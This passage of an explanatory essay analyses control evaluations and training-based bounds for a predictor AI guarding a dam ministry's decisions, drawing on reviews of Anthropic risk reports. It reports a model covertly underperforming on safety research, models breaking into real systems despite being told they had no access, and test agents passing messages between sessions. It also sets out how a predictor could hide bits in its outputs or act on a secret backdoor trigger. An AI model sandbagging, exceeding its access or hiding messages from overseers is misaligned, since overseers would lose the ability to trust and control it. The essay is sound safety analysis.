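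6. The safeguards will therefore keep the risk below the pass mark with the real predictor too.

The test supplies only the first statement. The premises about ability, goals, resemblance and outputs each need evidence of their own.

### Evidence for the premises

The evidence for the premise about ability comes from the earlier checks on the stand-ins' forecasting skill and on the red team's effort. One later attack would refute the premise if the real predictor could make it and it did more harm than any of the stand-ins did.

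The comparison of skill is also unreliable if the real predictor hides some of its ability while evaluators measure it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own AI models, lists related possibilities among its limitations: the models might have stronger covert capabilities or notice evaluations more often than the company believes, and their capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

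A red team that uses an AI model to build its stand-ins also has to consider that the model may do the job badly without saying so. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed their model adding unnecessary prerequisites and abandoning working solutions when it worked on safety. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. In most of the sessions where they first noticed the problem, the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. One researcher thought the model probably found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. Building a deceptive predictor is likely to look suspicious too, so the red team should check whether the model does better when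 they describe the same work differently.

The stand-in that aims for the harm event itself provides most of the support for the premise about goals. If a stand-in with some other goal causes more of that harm, the red team has optimized the first one poorly. If the ministry discovers a serious harm that its definition left out, it has to test again with a new definition, because better optimization will not help.

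To check the premise that the test resembles real use, the ministry can compare the first months of real questions and decisions with those in the test. It should look for kinds of question that the test lacked, and for engineers who follow the forecasts more closely than the simulated ones did. Even if the premise holds at first, the test will no longer resemble real use if the ministry hires more engineers or starts using the forecasts to decide which dams to close.

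The premise about outputs may be harder to check than it sounds, even though the developer wrote the scaffold, because developers have been wrong about what their systems could reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected them. The models broke into real systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search had missed some of the transcripts with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Those models were agents with tools, and a predictor has far fewer ways to affect the outside world, but it may still have some that nobody listed. For example, if the scaffold releases each answer as soon as it is ready,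 the delay is also an output.

### What 300 harmless runs show

Let a run be one simulated year of the ministry's questions and inspections. If the chance of harm in a run is p, then n independent runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 runs,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%.

If no harm occurs in 300 runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the tested stand-ins cause harm in at most about 1% of runs.

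Harmless runs are weaker evidence than they look. If the predictor always abstains, the ministry's risk is 0.1% a year. A risk of 1% would be an excess log-odds of 2.31, well above the pass mark of 0.5, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.165%. The evaluator would need about 1,800 runs, all harmless, to bring the upper bound down to the pass mark. Even a predictor that always abstained would fail that test 84% of the time, because dams sometimes fail anyway. A fair comparison would need about 50,000 runs with the stand-in and another 50,000 with constant abstention to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a risk of 0.165% from one of 0.1%. Most evaluators will find it more practical to measure a more common step towards the harm, such as a missed inspection of a dangerous dam.

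The calculation also requires independent runs. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 with each of ten stand-ins, and each stand-in either always or never gets past the safeguards. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

Runs can also influence one another. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a set of cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI intended its agents to work independently, but the agents found that they could leave notes for other test sessions in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Stand-ins that only return probabilities could hardly do this on purpose, but their runs would still be dependent if a scaffold carried a record from one run into the next.

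Doubts about the premises matter much more than the number of runs. If a premise fails, the test gives no limit on the risk, so the cautious assumption is that harm is then certain:

total risk ≤ P(all premises hold) × bound from the runs + P(some premise fails).

| Harmless runs | Bound if the premises hold | Bound with a 10% chance that one fails |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10.1% |
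| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

Using a hundred times as many runs lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point. Halving the chance that a premise fails lowers it to 5.9% with only 300 runs. These figures pessimistically assume that a failed premise always leads to harm. If it leads to harm only one time in five, the total is 2.9%, and failed premises still account for 2 points of it.

A 10% chance of failure is not an especially pessimistic estimate. If the premises about ability, goals, resemblance and outputs are independent, an evaluator must be 97.4% sure of each to get the chance of failure that low. The evidence for any one of them is seldom that good, so the ministry should probably spend its next month on a pilot study or a second red team rather than on more runs.

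### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

A pass supports a claim about every strategy the real predictor might use, while a failure needs only one strategy that works. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the safeguards have a serious weakness or that they have none. The red team finds a weakness 60% of the time if there is one, and reports a false success 2% of the time if there isn't. After a failed test, the probability of a weakness is

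0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 97%.

After a pass it is

0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29%.

Passing against five red teams with independent ideas would lower the probability from 50% to about 1%. If all five teams overlooked the same attack, the four passes after the first would barely lower it further.

A failed test can also mislead, because the simulated engineers may have been too trusting or the harm event may have occurred only on a technicality. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a wider complaint from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that many tests for scheming lacked hypotheses and control conditions and that people often exaggerated the results. Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme examples show what a model can do in particular circumstances, even if not what it would do in ordinary use. This reply is stronger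 for control evaluations than for most tests of scheming, because the red team openly gives the stand-in its goal and nobody has to infer from the result that the real predictor has one. The evaluations also include control conditions, which are the runs with an honest baseline and with abstention.

A pass cannot show that the real predictor has no hidden goal, because the test used a separately built stand-in and the results would have been the same either way. A developer who thought there was a 5% chance of a hidden goal before the test should still think so afterwards. A ministry that took a pass as proof of honesty might switch off a safeguard, and then the test result would no longer apply.

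### LawZero's bound on dangerous predictors

LawZero's theorem concerns the question that a control evaluation leaves open, which is how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor in the first place. A predictor is dangerous, as before, if its excess log-odds is above the limit A_safe. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band, among the networks that random initialization could produce. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous networks in a band.

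Suppose that at most one network in a million is dangerous in any band, and that training can raise this share at most fiftyfold. The chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is then at most 50 in a million, or one in 20,000, whichever band it lands in. The proof multiplies the probability of landing in each band by the share of dangerous networks in that band, and adds up the results. The bound holds at every step of training, so it also applies if a developer stops training early.

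The theorem requires C to be finite, but C could still be large. If it were a million in this example, the bound would be 100% and therefore useless. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training could favour dangerous networks only by accident.

They support their claim that R is tiny with a geometric argument. In the simplest version, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of d dimensions, and m of these dimensions matter for the harm. On average, a share m/d of the squared error falls in the harmful dimensions. If a predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches some higher value v, then

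dangerous share of the band ≤ exp[−(d/2) × D], where D = v ln(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d)).

If 100 of a million dimensions are harmful (m = 100, d = 1,000,000), the average share is 0.01%. If danger requires v = 1%, the dangerous share is at most about 10⁻⁷⁸⁶⁰. Bengio and colleagues expect the accidental help from training to depend on m rather than d. Even if that help were a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, it would make no practical difference.

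But if danger requires only twice the average share, v = 0.02%, the bound on the dangerous share is about four in a billion, and the same factor of 10⁴³ makes the theorem useless. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of a predictor's error has to serve the harm, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues also warn that dangerous networks may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss, because a band then contains many networks with such errors. Coarsened forecasts, for example, can do harm while raising the loss only slightly.

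### The chatbot and the independence assumption

In the mental-health example, the predictor checks a chatbot's replies and causes serious harm only if it wrongly judges 10,000 of them safe. The tiny share of such predictors comes from a simple calculation. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

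Bengio and colleagues present this as a rough illustration and say the 1% is invented. They note that the theorem itself does not assume independence, because R is the actual share of predictors with the whole pattern of errors, however those errors arise.

The warning matters because a network uses the same internal features for many questions, so its errors can share a cause. Suppose one predictor in a million tends to judge warm, agreeable replies to be safe, and that this tendency lets all 10,000 harmful replies through. The dangerous share is then at least one in a million, even if the calculation that assumes independent errors gives a lower figure. A goal would also be a shared cause, since a predictor with the goal of harming the users would make all the errors for that reason.

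Bengio and colleagues answer that a systematic misreading that helped to cause the harm would count as dangerous, so R already includes it. They expect it to conflict with so much other evidence that training would penalize it. This is plausible for a crude habit of misreading, which would also give wrong answers about many other conversations, but less convincing for a habit that matters only in rare conversations, about which the training data contain little evidence.

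For readers who doubt that C is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result that does not use C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the deployment becomes as safe as it would be with that posterior. But this result holds in the limit, and developers will deploy a network whose training stopped short of it.

Red-teaming can refute the claim that R is small but cannot certify it. Bengio and colleagues think certification would require either a structural argument or properly calibrated sampling within loss bands, and they suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy. Sampling is particularly hard in the low-loss bands where training ends, which matter most, because random networks almost never predict well enough to fall in them.

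### When the arguments back each other up

If all its premises held, passing a control evaluation would show that no predictor as able as the stand-ins is dangerous with these safeguards, so training could not produce a dangerous one. The theorem shows only that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, though such predictors may exist. Either conclusion would be enough for the ministry.

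This also means either argument can hold if the other fails. If a stand-in beats the safeguards, the theorem may still show that training would hardly ever produce such a predictor. If the developers break the rules of training, perhaps by keeping whichever version was most accurate after deployment, the theorem no longer applies, but the safeguards may still work.

Suppose the ministry thinks the argument from training has a 20% chance of failing and the argument from the control evaluation has a 10% chance. If the failures are independent, the probability that both arguments fail is 2%. If the evaluation argument fails only when the training argument also fails, that probability is 10%, and the training argument has added nothing. Even a modest overlap matters. With a 5% chance of a shared mistake that defeats both arguments, and otherwise independent failures, the probability that both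 fail rises from 2% to about 5.8%.

The most obvious mistake both arguments could share is in the definition of harm. Both concern the same harm event, so if the definition covers only deaths, neither protects against a predictor that gets useful actions blocked or ruins the landowners below a dam.

Both arguments may also depend on the predictor's own estimates of harm. Suppose the evaluator lets an honest model answer the guardrail's questions about harm during the test, and the stand-in answers only the ministry's questions. A pass then depends on the assumption that the harm estimates are honest, which the argument from training is supposed to establish. If training has produced a predictor that lies about harm, both arguments fail. This is another reason to use the harder test, in which the stand-in also answers the harm questions.

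Both may also rely on the same evidence about the world. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the exact posterior, whose only evidence is the training data. If the data contain no sign that a certain kind of forecast causes panic, a predictor that issues such forecasts does not count as dangerous. An evaluator who built simulated depositors from the same data would probably miss the panic too. Simulations based on new experiments with people avoid this problem.

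Some harms have only one argument against them. The theorem does not cover damage from a single modest error, so the ministry depends on the control evaluation to rule out one false answer about one dam. The theorem does not cover interacting copies either. Engineers might come to rely on a predictor over twenty years, and no affordable test lasts that long, so for harm from that reliance, the ministry may have to depend mostly on the argument from training.

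Lu and Bengio recommend surrounding the Scientist AI with different kinds of controls that are "partially independent". It is realistic to expect only partial independence. The ministry can make its arguments more independent by having a separate group write a second harm event, or by limiting the effect of forecasts in ways that do not use the predictor's estimates.

### The objection from the limits of filtering

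Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no outside filter can make an untrusted AI system safe in general. Their results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The main result concerns filters that read a user's prompt before the model does. A user can hide a harmful request in a *time-lock puzzle*, a coded message that anyone can create quickly but that takes a known, long computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot even tell that the prompt contains a puzzle. If the user and the model share a secret key, no efficient filter can find the request, even one that runs slower than the model.

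Another result is that for any model, there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter that reads the answers can distinguish them from the first model's. This is true even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

Ball and colleagues apply these results to the 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI, in which one instance could suggest experiments and a more powerful one could check that they are safe. They argue that even the more powerful instance may miss some dangerous experiments, and that if Scientist AIs are trustworthy, it is unclear why a second one is needed. Similarly, they argue that a Scientist AI guarding an agent has to be as intelligent as the agent, so people might as well use the guard for the work.

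One reply is that the theorems prove only that unfilterable models exist. Ball and colleagues agree that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but note that contrived attacks have become real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that had seemed theoretical. For a control evaluation, the theorems mean that no pass can rest on a general guarantee that the filter works, so the evidence has to concern the specific predictor, outputs and readers involved.

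A predictor's outputs leave much less room for hidden messages than ordinary text. Suppose a predictor can move each percentage up or down by one point without anyone noticing. Each answer can then carry about 1.6 hidden bits, and the ministry's 480 answers a year can carry about 760. Time-lock puzzles usually need a large number that is the product of two primes. At a common size of 2,048 bits, the predictor would take almost three years to send that number alone. Written explanations don't have this limit, which is another reason to keep them short or leave them out.

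The results also apply only to safeguards that have to recognize harm. A rule that engineers choose five of the ten extra inspections without seeing the forecasts limits the damage from any answer, without anyone having to identify the harmful ones. Constant abstention is the extreme case of such a safeguard. Ball and colleagues exclude it by requiring filters to let most innocent prompts through, and the ministry would exclude it because it makes the predictor useless.

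As for the duplicated intelligence, the predictor that answers a question in the 2026 design can also estimate the harm from releasing the answer. This puts intelligence and judgement in the same network, much as Ball and colleagues recommend, instead of using a weak filter to monitor a strong model, but a hidden goal could then corrupt both. People may also want a guarded agent because an agent can carry out long tasks, whereas a predictor only returns probabilities. In an example from Lu and Bengio, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw or to interrupt an essential service.

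The result about secret keys is harder to address, because a predictor could answer every test question honestly and lie only when a question contained a hidden signal. Neither the evaluator nor any efficient filter could find the signal, so more test questions would not help. Someone would have to plant the key during training first, and Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate data tampering from their analysis. A red team can still build a stand-in that behaves this way and give it the signal to test whether the remaining safeguards limit the damage.

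### How outside reviewers weigh such arguments

No control evaluation of a predictor has yet been available for outside review, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed similar arguments about Anthropic's models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had rated it very low in February.

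Anthropic built its case from several claims that roughly match the factors in Balesni and colleagues' formula for the risk from scheming. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without the company knowing. The claim closest to a control evaluation is that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if a model had such misalignment, and Anthropic called this only "somewhat likely". It therefore relied mainly on the models being well-behaved or unable to hide much.

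Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

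That last doubt determines how much the ministry can learn from a pass. In the earlier calculation, a pass lowered the probability of a weakness from 50% to 29% because the red team had a 60% chance of finding a weakness if one existed. If that chance were only 10%, a pass would lower the probability only to 47%, and the ministry would learn almost nothing.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that the model's capabilities are weak, will also become less convincing as models get stronger. An argument based on safeguards can still hold for stronger models if the safeguards improve too. A ministry that accepts a predictor because it is too weak to mislead anyone should record that reason and reassess the decision when it installs the next version.

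Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An outside reviewer of a control evaluation would similarly need to see the runs in which safeguards nearly failed, which a developer has little desire to publish.

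METR has repeatedly judged the conclusion of a risk report separately from the argument for it. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's tendencies and the reliability of monitoring, but still considered significant sabotage unlikely. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. METR had much more access to private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

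A reviewer of the ministry's evaluation could likewise separately assess the stand-ins' results and each of the premises about ability, goals, resemblance and outputs. The ministry would then know which premise its decision depends on most, and what new information should lead it to withdraw the predictor.
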